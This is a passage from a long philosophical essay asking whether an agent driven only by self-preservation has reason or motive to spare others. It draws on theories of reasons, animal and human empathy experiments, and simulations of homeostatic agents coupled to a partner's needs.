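5. If they couldn't, it is unclear what we mean by saying that they would be *irrational* not to get there.

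Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him cruel, selfish or brutal, and say that things would be better if he behaved differently. But if nothing in his motivational set would lead him to treat her better, Williams denies that he has a reason to.

By this test, an agent with only a self-preservation drive has no reason to spare others beyond its own advantage. Suppose the forager knows everything about the stranger in the ditch, including how much charge it holds, whether the casing is open and whether anyone is watching. Even if the forager deliberates perfectly, it will find a reason to drain the stranger and none to leave it alone. Most people, however, have some pity in their motivational sets, if only enough to step around the gouty toes. So if Williams is right, pity gives people their reason to spare a useless stranger, and a builder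 could give the forager such a reason only by adding something like pity to it.

Korsgaard replied, in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), that we can't tell from Williams's condition what sound deliberation can achieve. If Nagel's or Gewirth's argument worked, deliberation would lead every rational agent to concern for others, and Williams could accept that they all have a reason to show it. Her reply is correct, but it helps only if one of those arguments works, and only with agents that can follow it.

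Line 1 is also open to doubt. Mark Schroeder imagines Nate, who loves surprise parties but hates them when somebody spoils the surprise. If his friends are hiding in the next room, Nate has a reason to go in. He can't act for that reason, because learning of it would spoil the surprise. So an agent may have reasons that it can't reach by deliberating.

### Whether any desire will do

Schroeder agrees with Williams that reasons depend on desires, but in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) he tries to avoid the conclusion about the cruel husband. Most of us think that Katie's need for help is a reason for Ryan to help her, whatever he wants. Schroeder suggests that such a reason may hold for everyone because almost any desire would be enough to explain it.

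On Mark Schroeder's account, the dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because it helps explain why going would get him something he likes. Other reasons, such as reasons for belief, might not depend on any particular desire. True beliefs tend to help you get whatever you want, whether that is a new pair of shoes or world peace, so everyone who wants anything may have some reason to believe what is true. If Katie's need were connected to everyone's desires in a similar way, Ryan would have a reason to help her, and he would still have it if his desires changed.

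Schroeder adds two claims that make this more promising than it sounds. First, the desire is a background condition, not part of the reason. Ryan's reason is that Katie needs help, so he needn't be thinking about himself. Second, a reason's weight doesn't depend on how strong the desire is or how much the act promotes it. Your car contains enough iron to meet your daily requirement, and Schroeder accepts that this is a reason to eat it, though one of almost no weight. But weight doesn't depend on the desire, so even a slight connection with one could support a weighty reason.

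On Schroeder's account, the forager's desire for charge gives it no such reason, even if its stored target counts as a desire, which Smithies and Weiss would deny. Schroeder says that an act promotes something if it makes that thing more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. Sparing the stranger in the ditch is doing nothing, so it can't promote the forager's end of staying charged, whereas draining the stranger clearly does.

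If we instead compare sparing the stranger with draining it, sparing it doesn't make the forager more likely to have charge, because the stranger holds half a battery and is leaving tomorrow. Sparing it might bring some tiny benefit, such as less wear on the plug. Schroeder could allow that a tiny benefit supports a weighty reason, but this benefit exists because plugs wear out, and the harm to the stranger doesn't help explain it. The harm could be the forager's reason only if it helped explain why sparing the stranger keeps the forager charged.

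Schroeder shows how a desire-based theory could allow reasons that hold for everyone, but he does less to show that our reasons not to harm others are among them. The forager is a particularly bad case for him because it wants only something it can take from its victims. An agent that wanted friendship and conversation as well as survival would have many more connections to other people's welfare that his theory could use.

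### Reasons that owe nothing to a drive

Realists about reasons reject Williams's and Schroeder's view that our reasons depend on our desires. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), holds that facts about what is worth doing give us reasons, and that our desires don't. In one of his examples, your hotel is on fire and you can save your life only by jumping into a canal, but you don't want to jump, even after thinking clearly about all the facts. Williams has to say that you have no reason to jump. Parfit thinks you plainly do, because you would otherwise lose a life worth living.

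If the value of your life gives you a reason to jump even when you have no drive to save yourself, the value of a stranger's life could give you a reason not to push him into the fire even when you have no sympathy for him. On this view, the cruel husband has a reason to stop because of what he is doing to his wife. He has this reason whatever his drives are, though they may explain why he doesn't respond to it.

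A realist can therefore hold that an agent with only a self-preservation drive has a reason to spare others, but the drive contributes nothing to that reason. A machine that wanted only to turn on radios would have the same reason, because it depends on whether the victim has anything to lose. The case for sparing a hedgehog is thus much stronger than the case for sparing the neighbour.

The realist also has to say which things can have reasons. A falling rock has no reason to miss the hedgehog, however badly the hedgehog would be hurt. T. M. Scanlon, another realist, treats reasons as holding for agents who can recognise and respond to them. On this view, the forager may be more like the rock, and the reason to protect the hedgehog would belong to the builder, who could fit a sensor. A realist who thinks reasons can apply to agents unable to recognise them could still say the forager has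 a reason to protect the hedgehog.

The usual objection to realism is that such reasons are mysterious. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because just knowing about them would have to move us. A realist like Parfit can reply that you can know you have a reason without being moved by it, as the example of the man who won't jump shows.

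Sharon Street's 2006 objection is more troubling here because it starts from the drive to survive. Natural selection would have favoured creatures who thought their own survival worth pursuing, whether or not it was. If our judgements about reasons came from a process unrelated to their truth, they would be right only by luck. Street concludes that an agent's reasons must depend on that agent's attitudes.

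Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) used Street's argument against egoism. They point out that selection easily explains why people think they have special reason to look after themselves and their children. It doesn't so easily explain why anyone would think a distant stranger's good matters just as much, since acting on that belief would usually have reduced their ancestors' fitness. So they suggest that the argument undermines the egoist's principle but not impartial concern.

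Guy Kahane (2014) replied that impartial concern is open to the same objection. The conclusion that we should relieve a stranger's pain as readily as our own depends on the belief that pain is bad, which selection would also have given us. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that we know pain is bad from feeling it. This answer is plausible for a creature that has felt pain, but the forager couldn't give it because it has only a battery reading.

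## Do animals and people use their own pain and fear to avoid harming others?

Spinoza and Hume both thought that people feel some of one another's suffering. If animals do too, the pain and fear that protect an animal from harm also help to protect its neighbours. Researchers have tested this mostly with electric shocks, and they have found it easier to show that an animal avoids shocking another than to show its motive.

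### Monkeys that went hungry

In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman, with Stanley Wechkin and William Terris, published *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*. They taught 15 monkeys to pull one of two chains for food, depending on the colour of a light. Then they put a second monkey behind a one-way mirror and rewired one chain so that pulling it still brought food but also shocked the second monkey. Ten of the fifteen came to prefer the other chain, although they got a good deal less food as a result. Of the remaining five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days after seeing a shock, and another stopped for twelve days.

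It is strange for a self-preservation drive to make a monkey go without food for days. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain it well either, because a monkey that feared retaliation should have been more careful with a victim that could beat it in a fight, and the monkeys' relative size and dominance made no clear difference. Familiarity with the victim did make a difference, as did whether the monkey had received shocks itself.

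That last result fits the idea that a monkey uses its own pain to respond to another's. But a monkey that remembers being shocked also has more reason to fear that the chain will shock it next. The report is very short, and the experiment didn't test whether monkeys would also avoid a chain that set off something merely unpleasant, such as a loud buzzer, so some of them may just have been avoiding a frightening sight.

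### Rats and the shock lever

*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) used better controls. Each rat could press either of two levers for a sucrose pellet. The researchers first gave the rat four shocks in the compartment where its neighbour would later sit, then recorded which lever it preferred. On the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave the neighbour a one-second shock to the feet. The rat had 20 free choices a day.

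To measure how far each rat changed its habits, the researchers used the index

(*B* − *S*)/(*B* + *S*),

where *B* is the share of presses that went to the preferred lever before the shocks began and *S* is the share afterwards. A rat that went from 80 per cent to 40 per cent scores 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. A rat that gave up the lever completely scores 1.

Nine of the 24 rats shifted significantly, cutting their use of the shock lever by 25 to 80 per cent. Chance would have produced about one such rat. In a group of 14 whose levers never shocked anyone, one rat shifted. Another eight rats had neighbours that received as many shocks as the neighbours of the strongest switchers, but at times unrelated to the levers, and none of these eight shifted. So a rat changes levers only if it can connect its neighbour's distress with what it is doing.

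To avoid causing harm, the rats switched from an easy lever to a stiffer one, and from a lever that gave two pellets to a lever that gave one. When the harmful lever gave three pellets, they kept using it. This suggests that the shocks didn't matter very much to them, though it doesn't show that they were indifferent.

When Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, the rats avoided the harmful lever less. The drug didn't affect their behavioural flexibility, so it hadn't simply stopped them from changing their habits. The same laboratory had already found a possible mechanism in this region. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes cells that fired both when a laser hurt the rat and when the rat watched another rat receive shocks.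 Most of these cells did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear. The researchers could also use the cells' activity while a rat watched another's pain to work out how intense the rat's own pain was at other times. These cells are similar to the forager's gauge that responds to two batteries.

Other researchers have found broadly similar behaviour. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018), nine rats each heard a sound that signalled whether pressing a lever for sucrose would also shock a neighbour. According to *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (2022), the rats pressed less often and more slowly when it would. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, describes a later version of the two-lever task by Hess and colleagues. One lever gave food and shocked the neighbour, and the other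 did neither, so a rat had to give up all its food to spare the neighbour. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

These results don't show what the rats wanted. A rat that hated noise would learn to avoid a lever that set off a siren, but would have no reason to switch levers if the siren went off at random. The rats in the experiment showed the same pattern with squeaks instead of a siren. Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats*, "We don't know whether our rats had a selfish or altruistic motivation."

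### Numbing one's own pain

Researchers can ask people what their pain is like and change how much of it they feel. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, reasoned that if we use our own pain system to respond to other people's pain, then a treatment that dulls our own pain should also dull our response to theirs.

Researchers gave 49 people an inactive pill and convinced them that it was a powerful painkiller, while 53 others served as controls. Everyone then received electric shocks, some painful and some painless, and watched another person receive them. The placebo group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the controls did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower, and the unpleasantness of watching it 0.44 lower. Brain scans showed less activity in their anterior insula and midcingulate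 cortex, two areas that respond both to feeling pain and to seeing it.

In a second experiment, 50 people went through the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. With naltrexone, the placebo no longer relieved people's own pain, and their ratings of the other person's pain also went back up.

These results are hard to explain if the two kinds of pain have nothing in common. Another explanation, however, is that people who believe shocks have stopped hurting may assume the same for the person next to them, even after being told that this person took no painkiller. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to rule this out in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*. They gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, and told them that both pills were meant to improve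 the brain scans.

The researchers predicted that naltrexone would make people's own pain worse and increase their empathy. Instead, people reported less pain, by 0.43 standard deviations, and less unpleasantness when they watched the other person, by 0.36. Their estimates of how much the other person was suffering didn't change significantly, and naltrexone made no difference to how long they could keep a hand in cold water. It is interesting that people's own pain and their discomfort at another's moved together even when both moved the wrong way. But a theory gets only modest support from an experiment whose main prediction failed, and Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and still await replication elsewhere. (Another group has reported that the painkiller acetaminophen lowers empathy for pain.)

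For this question, people's actions matter more than their self-reports. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, told 90 participants that a stranger was about to receive six painful shocks, and that they could reduce the number by squeezing a handgrip hard. The half who had taken the sham painkiller chose to help less often than the others when their effort would prevent only one shock, but the two groups helped about equally when it would prevent more. The sham painkiller clearly reduced participants' own pain but had no significant effect on their ratings of the stranger's pain or of their own discomfort at it, so the earlier finding did not replicate.

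The effect may also depend on how the placebo works. The same laboratory found no drop in empathy when it used a sham painkilling gel on one part of the body instead of a pill (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*). If we responded to a picture of an injured hand by replaying pain in our own hand, numbing that hand should have reduced empathy.

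### Two patterns in the brain

In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) doubted that overlapping brain activity shows shared pain. The overlapping areas also respond to surprise, effort and many other things. Each small block of a brain scan covers thousands of nerve cells, so activity from two different groups of cells can appear in the same block.

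Researchers put 28 people in a brain scanner. In some trials they applied heat of 46, 47 or 48 degrees to a forearm or foot, and in others they showed photographs of injured hands and feet and asked people to imagine the injuries happening to them. Then they looked for patterns of activity across the whole brain that tracked how much pain people reported.

| | Telling strong heat from weak | Telling worse pictures from milder ones |
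|---|---|---|
| **Pattern for felt pain** | 100% | 32% (not significant) |
| **Pattern for observed pain** | 64% (not significant) | 100% |

Each pattern was very accurate for its own type of pain but no better than chance for the other. The pattern for observed pain involved brain regions that people use to think about what others believe and intend. A smaller experiment with 15 people, using electric shocks, also distinguished felt pain from observed pain.

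Klein's theory that pain is a command to protect one's own body might lead us to expect a difference between feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain, since a command to keep weight off my ankle does nothing to protect yours. However, the study used photographs of strangers' hands, which are a weak substitute for hearing someone scream in the next room. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't the most sensitive one for finding what the two experiences share.

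The two sets of findings are compatible if people share something less specific than pain. According to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025), one of the main challenges to the old consensus is that the common activity may represent arousal or general unpleasantness. In the forager's case, the neighbour's low-battery light could trigger a general alarm without moving the forager's own battery gauge. A flat battery, a jammed wheel or an overheating motor would trigger the same alarm. This alarm would still be part of the forager's equipment for protecting itself. Unlike a pain system that responded to others, though, it would indicate only that something was wrong somewhere, not what was wrong with the neighbour.

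### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. If we had to feel pain ourselves to recognise or care about it in others, these people should be indifferent to other people's pain.

Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested 12 patients born unable to feel pain in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients judged the pain in people's facial expressions as well as the control group did. But they tended to underestimate the pain in descriptions of painful events and in video clips of injuries that didn't show the victim's reaction, and the clips upset them less. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher estimates of pain, while empathy scores made no such difference in the control group.

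In *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 such patients while they looked at pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and midcingulate cortex responded normally, although these patients had never felt pain themselves. The more empathetic patients also showed stronger responses in areas near the midline of the brain, which suggests that they were inferring what most people know from experience.

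So people can mind someone else's pain without ever having felt pain themselves. Having felt it seems to help most when the other person shows no sign of suffering, such as when they are about to pick up a hot pan. But the patients had known grief, fear and disappointment, and could have drawn on these, so we can't tell from their cases whether a creature that had never felt bad in any way could mind anyone's suffering.

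### Fear and callousness

Psychopathy, a personality disorder that combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, seems to provide a way to test whether people with less fear are more likely to harm others. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken gave offenders a puzzle in which some wrong moves earned a shock. The most psychopathic offenders learned the puzzle as well as other people but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Lykken concluded that they had unusually little fear.

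James Blair proposed in 1995 that psychopaths lack a mechanism that makes most people stop when a victim shows distress, much as a dog may stop fighting when its opponent rolls over. He thought that children who feel this inhibition repeatedly come to dislike the thought of hurting anyone. His proposal is more specific than the idea that psychopaths don't care about frightening others because they hardly feel fear themselves. In 2008, Abigail Marsh and Blair combined 20 studies and found that antisocial people were particularly bad at recognising fearful faces, which fits his proposal. Marsh and colleagues later scanned 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Compared with 20 controls, the donors had a larger right amygdala, a structure involved in fear, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces.

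Some findings complicate the claim that psychopaths feel little fear. Joseph Newman and colleagues (2010) measured how strongly 125 prisoners startled when they expected a shock. The more psychopathic prisoners startled less when their attention was on something else, but not when the task made them attend to the threat. *Parsing Fear*, a 2016 research review by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil, found that psychopaths have trouble detecting and responding to threats, but found little evidence that they don't feel fear.

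Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls films of hands caressing, hitting or pushing away other hands. At first, brain areas that are active when people do or feel such things themselves responded much less in the offenders than in the controls. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Some psychopaths may therefore be able to use their own feelings to represent other people's, but not do so unless somebody asks.

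Lack of fear doesn't seem to be enough to make someone callous. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M., and she feels almost no fear of snakes, horror films or people who threaten her. Researchers who have studied her for many years describe her as friendly, not cruel. Even if low fear and callousness always went together, the reason could be that a child who doesn't mind punishment misses many of the lessons that teach other children to consider people's feelings.

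### Would a witness rather leave?

A person who feels something at another's pain may still care only about their own feeling. The psychologist Daniel Batson distinguished two responses to someone in need. *Personal distress* covers self-focused feelings such as alarm and upset. *Empathic concern*, which he usually called empathy, covers feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards the other person. The two can motivate different actions. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (2020) notes that sharing another's pain can lead to concern, but can also become a threat that leaves the witness less able to help.

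Batson told the two motives apart by giving the witness a way to leave. Someone who only wants to stop feeling bad should help if they have to keep watching, but go home if they can. If they want the victim to stop suffering, they should help in both cases, because going home doesn't end the victim's suffering.

In the best-known experiment, which Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she did a task. (She was an actor, and the broadcast was a recording.) After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and the rest knew they could leave. The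 researchers had also tried to vary empathy by giving each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very similar to the student's own or very different.

The numbers who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed different (low empathy)** | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| **Elaine seemed similar (high empathy)** | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

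Most of the students in the top row seem to have behaved like the forager that turns its camera away. They helped if they had to watch and left if they could, while those in the bottom row helped whether or not they could leave. Groups of 11 are very small, but Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments with other ways of making escape easy or hard. However, when they told students in one experiment that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who reported a lot of empathy mostly helped only when escape was difficult. These students may still have cared about Elaine but feared the pain more.

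The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a good egoist reply. Leaving the room ends the distress only if you stop thinking about Elaine. If your mother were in agony, you wouldn't expect to feel better just because you had left the room. So perhaps the high-empathy students helped because they expected the memory to trouble them. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could stop thinking about the person in need. People who felt empathy still helped when they expected this to be easy, as Batson would predict.

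Fear of disapproval is another self-protective motive that might explain the results. Batson and his colleagues asked students to befriend a lonely newcomer called Janet, and let some of them refuse without anyone finding out. Empathy increased helping whether or not anyone would know about a refusal. A defender of egoism could still argue that religious participants thought God was watching. People might also help because they have accepted a rule about helping, which would be neither selfish nor for Janet's sake. Experiments that test egoistic explanations one at a time can't rule out all of them, but each new explanation has to account for why people behave so much as if they cared.

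Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different doubt in 1997. They argued that people help others because they feel at one with them, not because they feel empathy. If the helper believed that she and Elaine were the same person, helping would be self-interested, and the idea of a self that expands to include others would have experimental support. But Cialdini's participants reported oneness by choosing between pictures of overlapping circles and saying how readily they would use the word "we". A husband might pick the circles that overlap most without thinking that he is his wife. When Batson's group repeated the work with changes to the method, empathy again predicted helping.

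McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) have since confirmed the link between empathy and helping in a preregistered study of 680 people. This is reassuring because many small experiments in social psychology have failed to replicate. But egoists never denied that link, and the dispute is about what witnesses do when they can leave.

We can learn less from the experiments on monkeys and rats than from Batson's, because the animals had no way to escape another's distress without also stopping the harm. A rat that leaves the shock lever alone both ends the squeaks and spares its neighbour. Repeating Batson's test would require a third lever that shut out the sight, sound and smell of the neighbour but let the shocks continue. A rat that preferred this lever would be relieving its own distress. If it still went to some trouble to stop the shocks, we would have much better evidence that it wanted them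 to stop.

### From caring for oneself to caring for others

In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland proposes that the brain system animals use to protect themselves evolved to make them care for others too. Circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus keep an animal alive by making it feel hunger, pain and fear. Early mammals had helpless young, and selection favoured mothers that kept them warm, fed and safe. Churchland thinks this happened through changes to the existing circuits, so that a mother felt anxious when her young were cold, crying or out of reach, and relieved when she had them back. The hormone oxytocin plays a large part in her account. In some species, further small changes extended this care to mates, relatives and companions. Humans then added learning, reputation and institutions.

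Her favourite evidence comes from voles. Prairie voles, unlike montane voles, usually form lasting pairs, and the two species have receptors for oxytocin and a related hormone, vasopressin, in different parts of the brain. That evidence now looks weaker, because in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors and found that they still formed pairs and raised young. The result doesn't refute the general idea, since other chemicals may do the same job, but it counts against explaining care by one hormone alone.

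Churchland's account fits the evidence from the rats' anterior cingulate cortex, and it fits the human evidence if what people share is a general alarm. It also explains how love for a calf could grow out of a bull's attachment to itself, which the Stoics left unexplained. On her account, selection produced that love over millions of years, without any bull having to reason its way from one to the other.

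But a desire's origin doesn't determine its object, as Steinberg argued about Spinoza. A mother whose fear for her child depends on circuits that once served only her own safety needn't be trying to make herself safe. Those circuits could also have produced a parent who wanted only to end her own anxiety, although Sober and Wilson's argument about reliability is some reason to expect that she would also want the child to be safe. We can tell these two kinds of parent apart only by offering them a way to escape the anxiety without helping, as Batson did in his experiments.

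Experiments like these concern motives, but if Williams is right about reasons, they bear on reasons too. Williams counted vivid imagining as part of deliberation, and Meffert's offenders responded more normally when they tried it. So a callous man who could care about his victim, but never tries to imagine what she feels, may have a reason to stop hurting her even by Williams's test. A realist like Parfit would say he has that reason whatever his motives.

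Churchland doesn't claim to deduce what we ought to do from facts about the brain. She thinks people usually work out what to do by weighing many considerations at once, including what they care about. That seems right as a description of how people decide, but someone who cared only about himself could weigh his considerations just as skilfully and give no weight to the harm he does to others.

A self-preservation drive doesn't by itself produce concern for others. Every rat in the two-lever experiment had felt the shocks and presumably disliked them, but fifteen of the twenty-four showed no significant shift away from the lever that shocked their neighbour.

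## What do artificial agents built to preserve themselves do to others?

It is hard to say why nine of the rats changed levers, because we can't observe a rat's goals. A researcher who builds an artificial agent chooses its goals, and so can give it only a drive to look after itself and see how it treats a partner in need.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed self-regulating machines, which they expected to cope better with a wide range of surroundings. Four years later, they and Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) went further, arguing that robots must be vulnerable and fully empathic if we are to prevent "sociopathic" ones. They criticised work on artificial empathy for concentrating on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses while leaving out feeling.

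Vulnerability and empathy are separate requirements, though, and it isn't obvious that vulnerability contributes much. S.M., the woman who feels almost no fear, is still friendly. According to Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio says an empathic machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Crable also explains that a builder might use vulnerability to shape behaviour by having the machine treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" and try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But somebody has to decide which actions upset it, and a builder could use the same method to make the machine avoid stealing or avoid telling the truth.

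### Hunger as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer usually rewards it for succeeding at a task, such as winning a game. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, the reward comes from improvements in the agent's own condition. The agent has a drive, *D*, which is small when its internal state is where it should be and grows as the state moves away. The reward for each step is

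*r* = β(*D* before the step − *D* after it),

where β is a fixed scaling number. A forager trained in this way would gain reward as its charge climbed from 20 per cent back to 40, and lose reward as it ran down again.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses this kind of reward in a simulation modelled on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food. Its partner has none and can't do anything to get it. At each step the possessor either eats or passes the food to the partner. An agent that gets no food has a 0.1 chance of going from fed to hungry, and once hungry it stays hungry until it eats. If either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends and a new one begins.

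The researchers compared four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor observes the partner's state | Partner's drive adds to the possessor's own |
|---|---|---|
| **No access** | No | No |
| **Observation** | Yes | No |
| **Coupling** | No | Yes |
| **Both** | Yes | Yes |

When the agent with the food had no access to its partner's hunger, it hardly ever passed food, and the runs stayed short however long it trained. Letting it observe the partner's hunger made no real difference. When its own state was coupled to the partner's instead, it passed food often and both agents lasted much longer. With both observation and coupling, it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

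### One step of the food-sharing case

Yoshida and Man defined the drive as minus the natural logarithm of a state's desirability, which they set at 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. The drive is therefore −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, for a fed agent and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, for a hungry one. A coupled possessor's total drive is its own plus *w* times its partner's, where *w* is the coupling weight, which they set at 0.5.

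A simplified calculation shows what the weight does. Suppose a fed possessor knows its hungry partner's state and cares only about the total drive after the next step, whereas the trained agents also took later rewards into account.

- If the possessor eats, it stays fed and the partner stays hungry. The total is 0.05 + 3.00*w*.
- If it passes the food, the partner becomes fed, but the possessor may go hungry. Its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.345, so the total is 0.345 + 0.05*w*.

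Passing is better when 0.345 + 0.05*w* is less than 0.05 + 3.00*w*. That means 2.95*w* must be more than 0.295, so *w* must be more than 0.1.

If the possessor is hungry too, passing leaves it hungry for certain. Eating is then worth 3.00 + 0.05*w* and passing is worth 0.05 + 3.00*w*, so passing is better only if *w* is more than 1. At the researchers' chosen weight of 0.5, the possessor should share when it is fed and eat when it is hungry.

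If *w* is zero, neither total includes the partner's drive. The possessor then has no motive to relieve the partner's hunger, however much it knows about it, which is why observation alone had no effect.

The calculation may also explain why possessors that were coupled to a partner but couldn't observe it gave away more food than the partner needed. At a weight of 0.5, a fed possessor does better to pass food whenever it estimates more than a one-in-nine chance that the partner is hungry, even if the partner probably isn't.

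This possessor can at worst keep its food, whereas the forager can drain its neighbour. We can extend the calculation to taking by supposing that an agent with no food can either do nothing or take a fed partner's energy, which leaves the taker fed and the partner hungry. A fed agent gains from taking only if *w* is below about 0.11, but a hungry one gains if *w* is below about 1.11. With a weight of 0.5, the forager would spare its neighbour at 85 per cent charge and drain it at 2 per cent, and Rousseau's pity would have much the same effect.

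### Carrying food to a partner

Yoshida and Man also tried a grid with five positions in a row. The food is at one end and the partner is stuck at the other, so the possessor has to carry the food across to the partner. Each agent's ideal energy level is 0. Energy falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 per meal, and the run ends if either agent's level leaves the range from −1 to 1.

In one version, the possessor had to work out the partner's internal state from its appearance. Both agents had the same fixed network, which turned an agent's internal state into five numbers that the other agent could see, something like a facial expression. The possessor trained a decoder on its own states and expressions, then applied it to the partner's expressions. These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents survived. The ranges cover two conditions, in which the possessor observed the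 partner's expression either decoded or unchanged.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| **Coupling** | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| **Both** | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

A partner that started with 0 energy and never ate would last 333 steps, so the runs with observation alone lasted about as long as it takes the partner to starve. The energy needed to help can't explain this, because a round trip takes ten steps and uses 0.03 units, the same as the possessor would use by standing still.

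The advantage of having both coupling and observation is less certain. The average of 2,147 steps has a margin of error of 558, and the average of 2,812 has one of 368, so the ranges overlap. Even an untrained decoder, with random settings, helped. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and say it needs more study. Perhaps some random decoders happened to give a reading that improved when the partner ate, which would fit the very wide spread of results in those runs.

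Coupling without observation had a drawback here too. Possessors fed the partner at a wide range of energy levels, even though overfeeding it also ends the run. An agent with a motive to keep its partner well can still harm it if it doesn't know what state the partner is in.

### A smaller agent with its wires cut

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested the same contrast in an agent simple enough that a reader can follow every calculation. The agent predicts the result of each possible plan and scores the plan by what its own internal state would be. It doesn't learn. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's shortfall, so λ has the same role as *w*.

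In the simplest task, the possessor has one item of food and an energy level of 0.55, while the partner has an energy level of 0.20. In the exact solution, the possessor switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. Eating leaves the possessor with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. Passing lowers the possessor's final energy by 0.25 and raises the partner's by the same amount, so it makes sense that the possessor passes only when the partner's shortfall counts for almost as much as its own.

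A second task took place in a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. The uncoupled agent fetched the food and ate it. The coupled agent carried the food past the hazard and gave it to the partner at the ninth step. The coupled agent finished with 0.605 units of energy, compared with 0.745 for the uncoupled agent, and its partner finished with 0.27, compared with 0.02 for the uncoupled agent's partner.

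Sanyal then interfered with the coupling. The agent stopped helping when he cut the coupling or fed false information about the partner's energy into it. It kept helping after a sham operation that left the coupling working. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so the helping must have depended on the coupling carrying accurate information about the partner.

The agent's success also depended on how hard it was to stay alive. It rescued the partner at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1 when moving and resting used little energy, but didn't help at any tested weight when they used more. So a lack of helping in a harsh environment doesn't show that the coupling is missing.

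The finding about observation is less informative than the one about coupling. When λ is zero, nothing connects the partner's state to the score, so the agent is bound to ignore it. Sanyal acknowledges this and doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in a richer system. For example, a forager that could reason about repeated meetings might use what it observed to keep a useful neighbour alive.

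### Did concern grow out of the drive?

One could read these experiments as showing that self-preservation leads to concern for others once an agent can feel their distress. Another reading is that the researchers gave the agent a second goal, its partner's well-being.

Sanyal resists the second description of his own agent. He argues that coupling isn't a reward for helping under another name, because the planner never scores the partner's welfare. The partner's state only disturbs the agent's regulation of itself. That is a real difference in how the agent works, but it is harder to find one in the simulation by Yoshida and Man. If we put their coupled drive into the formula for reward, we get

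*r* = β(reduction in own drive) + *w*β(reduction in partner's drive).

The possessor receives its own reward plus half of what the partner would receive for the same step. A programmer who wanted to reward the possessor for feeding its partner could have written the same formula. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, nearly accepts this when it concludes that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will share.

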